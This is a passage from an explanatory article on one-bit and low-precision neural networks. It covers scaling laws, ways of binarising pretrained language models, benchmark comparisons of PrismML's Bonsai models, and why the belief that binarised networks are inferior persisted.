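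The method also changes the straight-through estimator so that it passes the gradient back to a number only if rounding moved that number by at most half the gap between neighbouring levels. The researchers call this a trust mask, because a gradient calculated with a badly rounded number may be a poor guide to how the original should change. With one bit, the gap is very wide, so they had to narrow the trusted range at its outer ends.

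A mask like this could leave some weights permanently without a gradient. The Hadamard step makes that less likely, because the mask applies to the mixed numbers and each original weight contributes to many of them. In a small 8-bit model, 69% of the entries masked about halfway through training still had no gradient near the end without the Hadamard step, compared with 30% with it.

### What a one-bit parameter is worth

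Panferov and colleagues summarise their results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data:

L = A/(N·eff(P))^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and P is the number of bits in each weight and activation. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, E, α and β to their training runs. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the training data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. eff(P) is the value of a P-bit parameter relative to a 16-bit one.

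The law gives two models trained on the same amount of text the same loss when N × eff(P) is the same for both. At one bit, eff is 0.02, so matching 100 million 16-bit parameters takes 100 million/0.02 = 5 billion one-bit parameters. The table repeats this calculation for the other formats.

| Bits per weight and activation | eff | Parameters needed | Memory for weights | Memory relative to 16-bit |
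|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5,000 million | 625 MB | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 625 million | 156 MB | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 233 million | 87 MB | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 143 million | 71 MB | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 98 million | 98 MB | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 100 million | 200 MB | 1 |

By this estimate, the one-bit model needs three times as much memory as the 16-bit one, and the four-bit model only about a third as much. The one-bit figure is rough because an eff of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025 before rounding, which puts the memory at 2.5 to 4.2 times that of the 16-bit model. It is also an extrapolation, since the largest one-bit model had 800 million parameters. Under the law, these are equivalent to 16 million 16-bit parameters, fewer than in the smallest 16-bit model the researchers trained.

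The ranking for computation depends on how one counts it. Panferov and colleagues multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits, which gives the same ratios as memory. The measure used for PokeBNN multiplies the two bit widths, which favours one-bit models more. By that measure, the 5-billion-parameter model needs about a fifth as much computation as the 16-bit one, but still more than twice as much as the four-bit one.

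### When smaller formats also get more data

The main graph in *QuEST* makes one-bit models look better than the table does. It plots loss against memory, but every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter. At equal memory, models with fewer bits per weight therefore have more parameters and train on more text. A 16-bit model with 100 million parameters trains on 10 billion tokens, while a one-bit model that takes up the same memory has 1.6 billion parameters and would train on 160 billion.

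According to the law, those 1.6 billion parameters are equivalent to only 32 million 16-bit ones, which raises the first term of the loss, while the extra text lowers the second. Panferov and colleagues report that one-bit models do worse than 16-bit ones on this graph without the Hadamard step, which implies that they don't with it. But a model with 16 times the parameters and 16 times the text takes about 256 times as much computation to train. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a developer who has plenty of text and wants the smallest possible file. This comparison doesn't show that the formats are equally good when both models are trained on the same text.

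The researchers also trained models of 30 to 200 million parameters in which only the weights had low precision. One-bit weights did far better in these models. Two-bit weights gave the lowest loss for a given amount of memory, and one-bit weights were competitive with three-bit ones. As in Intel's experiments with AlexNet, most of the damage seems to come from binary activations.

### Binarising a model that is already trained

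Developers can avoid much of the cost of training a one-bit model by starting from an existing 16-bit one. But keeping only the signs of the existing model's weights destroys most of what it has learned. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models*, found that this raised the loss to more than 10, close to that of an untrained model.

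Their method, BinaryLLM, binarises the weights gradually. It divides each weight by the average size of the weights that share its scale, then replaces the result x with

tanh(tx)/tanh(t),

where t increases during training. When t is small, this is almost the same as x. When t is large, it is almost the sign of x. For x = 0.5, the formula gives 0.50 at t = 0.1, 0.61 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 5. The backward pass uses the gradient of this same curve, which avoids the mismatch that the straight-through estimator creates. After training, the sign function replaces the curve.

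BinaryLLM binarises only the weights inside the transformer layers. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of language understanding and general knowledge.

| Original model | Parameters | 16-bit | One-bit weights | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM | 135 million | 49.1% | 42.8% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.3 billion | 55.2% | 48.7% | 6.5 |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 65.0% | 57.0% | 8.0 |

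Random guessing would score about 36% on these tests. The smallest model kept about half of its advantage over guessing, and the largest kept nearly three-quarters. Larger models may tolerate binary weights better, but three models with different training histories are weak evidence for this.

The result looks better when the models are compared by memory rather than by architecture. The one-bit model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.0%, slightly higher than the 16-bit model with 1.3 billion, and its binarised layers take up about a seventh of the memory of the corresponding 16-bit layers. The embeddings stay at higher precision, so the saving for the whole model is smaller.

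### Better-trained models lose more

Tu and colleagues also binarised two small models of similar size. The average score of Pythia, which has 160 million parameters, went from 40.6% to 40.9%. SmolLM, which is smaller but much better trained, fell from 49.1% to 42.3%. It still scored higher than the binarised Pythia, so a developer would do better to start from the stronger model.

Pythia's average is misleading because the model gained 7 points on one test of yes-or-no questions and scored lower on most of the others. Without that test, Pythia lost about 1 point on average and SmolLM lost about 8, so the contrast remains. Pythia also had less room to fall, as it started only about 5 points above guessing. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024), by Xu Ouyang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with a much larger set of models, which they rounded to a few bits after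 training.

The 16-bit models that BitNet matched were lightly trained, so its result doesn't show that a low-precision model can match a thoroughly trained one. Ma and colleagues trained the models in their main comparison on 100 billion tokens, while the developers of Llama 3 used trillions. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the ternary BitNet with 3 billion parameters scored 50.2%, nearly 15 points below the 16-bit Llama 3 of the same size.

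### How many bits a parameter stores

Better-trained models lose more, possibly because they store more information in each parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024) by training language models on made-up biographies and testing which facts they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

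A one-bit weight can't store more than one bit, because W binary weights have only 2^W possible settings. If a 16-bit model stores 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a one-bit model needs at least 2 to 3.6 times as many parameters to hold the same information. A one-bit model with the same layout may therefore be unable to match a thoroughly trained 16-bit model on memorised facts, however it is trained. A one-bit model that uses the same amount of memory could still match it, because the 16-bit model uses 16 bits of memory to store each 2 to 3.6 bits of information.

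The storage limit applies to memorised information, and a model may need much less of that to follow instructions or solve equations than to recall facts. If limited storage were the main problem, scores on tests of factual knowledge should fall most.

### Bonsai 8B

The most capable models with one-bit weights come from PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers. In March 2026, its *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* introduced a model with 8.2 billion parameters whose large weight tables are all binary, including the embeddings and the output layer. According to the model card, *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit*, each group of 128 weights shares one 16-bit scale, which brings the average to 1.125 bits per weight. The company calls its design proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result comes from the training method.

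The table compares Bonsai 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which has the same layout, and with Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Qwen3 8B, 16-bit | Bonsai 8B, one-bit | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 83.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 55.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 82.3 | 73.8 | 63.4 |
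| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.5 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| BFCL v3 (using software tools) | 81.0 | 65.7 | 51.5 |
| Average | 79.3 | 70.5 | 67.1 |
| Size | 16.4 GB | 1.15 GB | 16.1 GB |

Bonsai keeps 89% of Qwen3's average score. Its largest loss, 17.3 points, is on the knowledge test. The storage argument predicts this, because Bonsai's 1.15 GB amount to about 9 billion bits, whereas 8.2 billion parameters holding 2 bits each would contain about 16 billion. Bonsai also scores lower than Llama 3.1 on the knowledge test, despite having a higher average. But its loss on tool use is nearly as large, and the tool-use test depends much less on memorised facts.

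Comparing Bonsai with 16-bit models exaggerates its memory advantage. PrismML plotted Bonsai against 20 models, counting Qwen3 0.6B as 1.2 GB, its size at 16 bits. A more demanding comparison would use a larger model stored in a "four-bit" format, which usually averages about five bits per weight. Qwen3 1.7B would then take about 1.1 GB, roughly the same as Bonsai 8B.

When the activations stay precise, binary weights speed up text generation much more than prompt reading. On a Mac with an M4 Pro chip, Bonsai 8B generates 131 tokens per second, compared with 16 for a 16-bit version. It reads a prompt at 472 tokens per second, compared with 434 for the 16-bit version. The chip can use each weight for many prompt tokens at once, so prompt-reading speed depends more on arithmetic than on memory, and existing chips do that arithmetic no faster with one-bit weights.

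### Bonsai 27B

In July 2026, PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* presented one-bit and ternary versions of Qwen3.6 27B, a larger model that also accepts images. The one-bit version takes up 3.9 GB instead of 54 GB and runs on a phone. According to a copy of the company's model card that w3ss posted in *Bonsai 27B gguf*, the one-bit version averages 76.11 over 15 tests, or 89.5% of the 16-bit model's 85.07.

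The last column of the table divides the points the one-bit model missed, out of 100, by the points the 16-bit model missed. A value of 2 means the one-bit model missed twice as many.

| Category | 16-bit | Ternary | One-bit | Points missed, relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 1.8 |
| Programming | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 1.6 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 1.7 |
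| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 1.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 1.5 |

The one-bit model loses the most points on using tools, working with images and following instructions. Its largest drop, from 82.9 to 61.3, is on τ²-Bench, in which a model uses tools to help simulated customers. The image results are harder to interpret because the part of the model that processes images has 4-bit weights.

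PrismML describes mathematics and programming as "nearly untouched". The one-bit model loses under 4 points in mathematics, but the 16-bit model makes so few errors on these tests that this loss means about 80% more errors. By this measure, mathematics is affected the most, and the categories differ much less than they do in points lost. Knowledge tests also don't stand out as they did with the 8B model, so lack of storage can't be the whole explanation.

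The one-bit model compares very well with conventionally compressed ones, even one more than twice its size. On AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics contest, the one-bit Bonsai scores 87.1 and the 16-bit model 93.3, but a conventional "two-bit" version of Qwen3.6 27B scores 57.5. That version, which really averages 2.8 bits per weight, takes up 9.4 GB and scores 72.7 overall. A conventional "four-bit" version scores 85.0 overall, essentially the same as the 16-bit model, but takes up 17.6 GB. Binary weights are therefore useful mainly when there isn't room for the four-bit version, and someone with 20 GB to spare would gain little from them.

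### Outside tests and later releases

Most of these figures come from PrismML itself. In one outside test, the developers of hipfire, a program for running language models, found the one-bit 27B model statistically indistinguishable in quality from their own best compressed version, which was 2.3 times as large. If that version has the same number of parameters, it averages about 2.6 bits per weight. The test therefore supports the company's claim to beat conventional compression, but it isn't evidence that one-bit weights match 16-bit ones.

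PrismML has since come closer to a match with ternary weights. In September 2026, its *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reported an average of 83.9 for a ternary version of Qwen3.8 27B, or 98.2% of the original's 85.4. Allowing a third weight value makes the file larger than a one-bit model's. The company gives the ternary model's size as 5.9 GB, but the version of its first ternary 27B model described in *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* takes up 7.2 GB, about what two bits per weight would require.

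*Bonsai 2 27B* (2026), a report from the German technology site KIberblick, says that early tests cast doubt on the 98.2% figure. PrismML's own later results also show how much an average can hide. In November, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* compared the September model and its successor on tasks with many steps, where one early mistake can ruin the rest.

| Test | Qwen3.8 27B, 16-bit | Bonsai 2, ternary | Bonsai 2.5, ternary |
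|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| DeepSWE (longer software tasks) | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld (tasks across several apps) | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |

The model that had kept 98.2% of the average score solved none of the DeepSWE tasks. Two months later, its successor recovered most of the loss with the same base model, ternary weights and 5.9 GB size, so the ternary format can't have caused the part that was recovered. The remaining gap may still understate how much the format hurts performance, because PrismML worked specifically on long tasks and the same work might have improved the 16-bit model.

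These results don't directly apply to binary weights. The smaller models PrismML (2026) released in October, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, are also ternary, and the company has published no comparable results on long tasks for a one-bit model.

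## Why did the belief that binarised networks are inferior persist?

The belief persisted mainly because it agreed with the comparisons researchers ran. They usually took a network designed for real numbers and binarised it, which made it less accurate on large image sets. Many blamed a lack of "representational capacity", which sounds like what Constantinides disproved. But they were counting the values that numbers inside a network can take, and that count doesn't determine which functions the network can compute.

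### The belief in its holders' words

Some early work was optimistic. *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (2017) accepted that binarised networks perform about as well as continuous ones and used the geometry of long binary vectors to explain why. The results it tried to explain came from tests on small images.

Results on ImageNet made binarised networks look worse. In *Bi-Real Net*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2018) noted that AlexNet's accuracy had fallen from 56.6% to 27.9% when Rastegari and colleagues binarised it by the earliest method. Liu and colleagues concluded that the capability of conventional binarised networks "is not sufficient to cover the great diversity in large-scale datasets", and blamed "low representational capacity". But they also wrote that the potential of these networks had yet to be fully explored.

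In *Rethinking Arithmetic for Deep Neural Networks*, Constantinides reports "the general view in the implementation community", the people who build hardware, that binarised networks can't always classify complex data as well as more precise ones. He doesn't name anyone who holds this view. His evidence is that chips sold by companies such as Imagination Technologies and Arm typically went no lower than 4 or 8 bits of precision.

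The 2020 survey *Binary Neural Networks*, by Qin, Gong and colleagues, says that binarised networks "inevitably suffer from the performance degradation". *Boosting Binary Neural Networks via Dynamic Thresholds Learning* (2022) says that the accuracy gap "limits its application", especially on large datasets. The belief that binarisation limits a network's capacity has also persisted. According to *BD-Net*, one-bit precision significantly reduces a network's representational capacity and so its performance. Gupta and colleagues write that using a single sign as the activation "limits their representational capacity".

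An accuracy gap is a measurement that can shrink as methods improve, but attributing it to low capacity makes it seem permanent. None of these statements is a claim that there is a function no binarised network can compute, whatever its size, and only such a claim would contradict the theorem.

### A capacity 3.4 × 10³⁸ times lower

Guo and colleagues claim in their paper on BNext that binarised networks have a representation capacity 3.4 × 10³⁸ times lower than real-valued ones.

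They cite *AdaBin*, in which Tu, Chen and colleagues (2022) say that a 32-bit floating-point number has 6.8 × 10³⁸ unique states and a binary number has two. The ratio is 3.4 × 10³⁸.

A 32-bit number can have only 2³² states, or about 4.3 billion, because each bit doubles the number of possible patterns. It would take 129 bits to reach 6.8 × 10³⁸.

The figure seems to be the width of the format's range. The largest finite number in the format is (2 − 2⁻²³) × 2¹²⁷, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the lowest is its negative, so the two are 6.8 × 10³⁸ apart. The format can represent only a few billion of the numbers in between, and near the top of the range neighbouring values are about 2 × 10³¹ apart.

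*MeliusNet* (Bethge, Bartz and colleagues, 2020), which shares three of BNext's four authors, had used the right count two years earlier. It says that binarisation reduces the number of possible weight values from up to 2³² to 2, which is a factor of about 2.1 billion.

Even the correct count applies to a single number, not a whole network. Thirty-two binary weights together have 2³² possible settings, as many as one 32-bit weight. *Learning to Train a Binary Neural Network* (2018) expresses this in bits, as an information density that is theoretically 32 times lower. That sounds much less dramatic than a factor of billions, and it is easier to use because binarisation cuts storage by the same factor.

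The number of states is also a poor guide to accuracy. In 2016, binarising ResNet-18 lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 27 points. By 2022, BNext-18 came within about a point of the original, although a binary number still had only two states. *AdaBin*, by Tu and colleagues, also keeps two states, but lets training choose which two values each layer uses in place of +1 and −1.

### Other ways to count capacity

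Liu and colleagues define the representational capability of an array of numbers as the number of configurations it could have. In their example, a set of binary feature maps with 32 channels of 14 × 14 entries has 6,272 entries, and therefore 2⁶²⁷² possible configurations.

Each entry in the next layer's output is a sum of 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 products. The sum is an even number between −288 and 288, so it has 289 possible values, and Liu and colleagues count 289⁶²⁷² possible configurations for the whole output. The sign function then cuts this back to 2⁶²⁷². If a shortcut carries the real-valued numbers past the sign function and adds them to the following layer's output, they count 289² = 83,521 possible values for each entry.

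The layer can produce far fewer configurations than its output array could hold. Once training has fixed the weights, the sums depend only on the binary input. There are 2⁶²⁷² possible inputs, so there are at most 2⁶²⁷² possible outputs, however many values each entry could take on its own.

The shortcut is still a good idea because it preserves information that the sign function would discard and lets gradients bypass that function during training. Since either effect could explain the gain in accuracy, the gain is weak evidence that low capacity was the original problem.

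*Binary Event-Driven Spiking Transformer* (2025) instead measures the largest number of distinct values in a feature map. On ImageNet, this number was far lower for its binary network than for the full-precision version, and the paper attributes the binary network's unsatisfactory accuracy to this loss of information. But a sum of a few hundred one-bit products can take only a few hundred values, whatever the network has learned, so the number would be just as low in a binarised network that classified every image correctly.

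The capacity claim is true of a single activation, which carries less information when it has one bit. But a binarised network isn't necessarily less capable overall, because it can have more activations.

### Constantinides's explanation

Constantinides asks why binarised networks do worse in practice if, as his theorem shows, they can compute everything. He answers that designers choose a layout for real numbers, then change the number format without changing the layout. He draws a corollary: "Accuracy-optimal network topology depends on finite-precision datatype." In other words, the most accurate layout for one-bit numbers is different from the most accurate layout for 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

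The theorem doesn't imply this, because one layout can be the best for every format if there is no limit on size. With binary weights, a fully connected network can compute any Boolean function, including the most accurate classifier possible, if it has enough hidden neurons to give every accepted input its own pattern detector. A network with the same layout and 4-bit weights can do the same by using only the weights +1 and −1, provided its neurons can also output those two values.

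The format matters when size is limited. For example, the earlier neuron with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 needs repeated connections or extra neurons if its weights must be binary, so the smallest layout for its function depends on the format. But this is one small example, and the theorem gives no information about size.

A corrected corollary would be that the best layout within a given budget can depend on the number format, which is plausible and has a good deal of evidence behind it. Constantinides's explanation of the accuracy gap depends on the stronger claim that unsuitable layouts cause most of it. His proof rules out a lack of generality as a cause, but layout, size and training remain candidates, and he presents no experiment that separates them.

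### How often did researchers keep the layout?

The practice that Constantinides describes is well documented. Qin and colleagues classify 36 methods for binary and other low-precision networks by whether they alter the network's structure. They list 26 that leave it unchanged, five that only reorder existing layers, four that add shortcuts, and one, by Mishra and colleagues at Intel, that widens the network.

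Bethge and colleagues say that earlier work used layouts such as AlexNet and ResNet without adapting them to binary numbers. The only exceptions they know of are Bi-Real Net and an earlier design of their own. Zhao, Ning and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint about most of the field in *BARS*.

Many methods treat the real-valued network as the ideal and try to make the binary numbers approximate it as closely as possible. Qin and colleagues call this a common practice and explain that a closer approximation is expected to bring the accuracy closer too. Researchers who work this way have little reason to look for a layout different from the real-valued network's. The practice probably also encouraged people to think of a binarised network as a damaged copy of a real-valued one, though that is an inference.

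Keeping the layout could waste a lot of computation. The first layer of an ordinary ResNet-18 performs less than 7% of the network's operations. In the 18-layer Bi-Real Net, this layer stays at 32 bits while most others become binary, so its share rises to 65% when operations are counted the same way as for BNext. Bethge and colleagues replaced it with three smaller layers that need about 40% fewer operations, which raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points in all six networks they tried.

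Other standard parts of deep networks also suit real numbers better. Many networks have bottlenecks, which sharply reduce the number of channels between layers to save computation. The remaining channels can still carry plenty of information with 32-bit values, but not with one-bit values. *Learning to Train a Binary Neural Network* therefore proposes removing or widening bottlenecks. In its preliminary tests on DenseNet, though, removing them was not enough for satisfactory accuracy.

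The depth-wise convolutions that make MobileNet efficient are another example. ReActNet avoids them, and when *BD-Net* put them back, ReActNet's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.4% to 60.7%. *BD-Net* then introduced better ways to binarise these layers, so a layout that looks unsuitable for binarisation may only need a better method.

Automated searches support the same conclusion. In *BATS*, Bulat, Martinez and Tzimiropoulos (2020) found that applying ordinary architecture search directly to binarised networks gave very poor results. They had to define a new set of candidate layouts and search among binary networks from the start. Zhao and colleagues report that the layout their search found was 6 points more accurate on ImageNet than hand-designed binary versions of ResNet-18 with similar resources.

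These studies rarely test whether the new layouts would help real-valued networks just as much. Bethge and colleagues point out that neither of the two earlier exceptions checked this. A layout that helps both kinds of network equally improves the binarised one without closing the accuracy gap.

By 2024 the layout explanation had become common. *NAS-BNN* (2024) says later research has shown that inadequate architecture causes poor accuracy on large datasets, and it cites Bi-Real Net as part of the evidence. *Binary Event-Driven Spiking Transformer* appears to cite the same work for the claim that low representational capability is the cause. Both readings are understandable, because Liu and colleagues identified a lack of capacity as the problem and changed the layout to address it.

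### Weak training and strong competitors

Poor training made the accuracy gap look larger than it was. Bethge and colleagues retrained four earlier binarised networks without changing their architectures, and ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The 34-layer Bi-Real Net, for example, went from 62.2% to 63.3%. A version of MeliusNet with almost the same size and number of operations scored 65.7%, so a better architecture added another 2.4 points.

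*Binary Ensemble Neural Network* (Zhu, Dong and Su, 2018) concludes from a series of experiments that the errors of binarised networks come mainly from unstable training and from a lack of robustness, both during training and afterwards. *SURGE* (2026) still attributes the errors to mismatched gradients and the difference between binary and continuous values.

Binarised networks also had strong competition from small real-valued ones. In 2020, Bethge and colleagues compared the 34-layer Bi-Real Net with a half-width MobileNet of similar size. MobileNet reached 63.7% accuracy with 149 million operations, while Bi-Real Net reached 62.2% with 193 million. Bethge and colleagues presume that differences like this are why compact real-valued networks were more popular in practice. An engineer who knew these figures had a good reason to choose MobileNet, even with no view on what binarised networks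 can do in principle.

MeliusNet closed that gap, with 64.1% accuracy at 150 million operations, but by then newer versions of MobileNet had moved further ahead. The same happened with larger networks. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the latest binarised networks were still about 10 points behind the latest full-precision ones, although some had come close to the much older ResNet-18. The gap lasted partly because real-valued networks kept improving.

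The theorem gave practitioners little reason to reconsider, because it proves only that a suitable network exists. An engineer needs one that fits on the chip and that training can find. This explanation of why the proof changed few minds is inferred from what the proof leaves out, and practitioners are not on record as giving it. The idea was also familiar to people working on binarised networks. Kim and Smaragdis had started from the assumption that some network can represent the required Boolean functions efficiently, and then concentrated on how to train it.

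### Did the hardware stand in the way?

Constantinides thinks the belief influenced the hardware. Designers saw that binarised networks were less accurate, so manufacturers supported 4-bit and 8-bit numbers instead. The hardware may also have reinforced the belief, since people have little reason to develop large binarised networks if their chips can't run them quickly.

In 2017, Mishra and colleagues wrote that a GPU "cannot take advantage of very low-precision operations". On FPGAs and custom chips, such operations were between 6.5 and 100 times as efficient as 32-bit ones. The team's triple-width ResNet-34 was therefore attractive on those chips but too slow on the GPUs that most researchers used.

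NVIDIA's Turing chips of 2018 could multiply binary matrices, but only through a programming interface that NVIDIA labelled experimental. The A100 of 2020 could do so too, but the H100 that followed seems to have lost direct support. A company planning a product around binary operations could hardly rely on the next chip to support them.

Hardware can't explain the accuracy results, however. Any processor can simulate a binarised network by storing +1 and −1 as ordinary numbers. This is slower but gives the same answers, and researchers normally train binarised networks this way. Tripling the width of every layer requires about nine times as much computation per training run, which may have discouraged people from trying larger designs, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The belief also persisted while NVIDIA's chips supported binary arithmetic.

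### Researchers who disagreed

Several groups did try larger designs, and they had no obvious trouble getting attention for their work. In 2018, Mishra and colleagues presented their wide networks as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Other researchers then treated widening as one more technique for recovering accuracy. Qin and colleagues classify it under methods for reducing quantisation error, and Bethge and colleagues describe it as an approach that "does not change the architecture".

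In 2018, Zhu and colleagues combined several binarised networks into an ensemble and reported that it could be more accurate than a single full-precision network with the same architecture. An ensemble is larger than one network, so this is another way of adding binary neurons. Qin and colleagues discuss the result at some length in their survey. They relay the conclusion that the number of neurons matters more than the number of bits, and that real-valued neurons may be unnecessary, while noting that the ensembles sometimes overfit. A few pages later, they still say that binarised networks inevitably perform worse.

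This contradicts the belief less than it seems to, because the dissenters compared a larger binarised network with a smaller real-valued one, whereas most statements of the belief assume that the two have the same layout. *Searching for Accurate Binary Neural Architectures*, for example, says that most of the best binary networks can't match full-precision accuracy, but also reports comparable accuracy on ImageNet after giving every layer four times as many channels.

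*Widening and Squeezing* (2020) found much the same on CIFAR-10. A binary ResNet-20 with three times the usual width was almost as accurate as the full-precision version, and wider ones did better still. Extra depth was less effective, as the double-width network beat a binary ResNet-110 that had more parameters. The paper conjectures that binary features have a lower representation ability than full-precision ones, and that a network therefore needs more of them. One could instead take the results as evidence that binarised networks are not inferior, provided they are wide enough.
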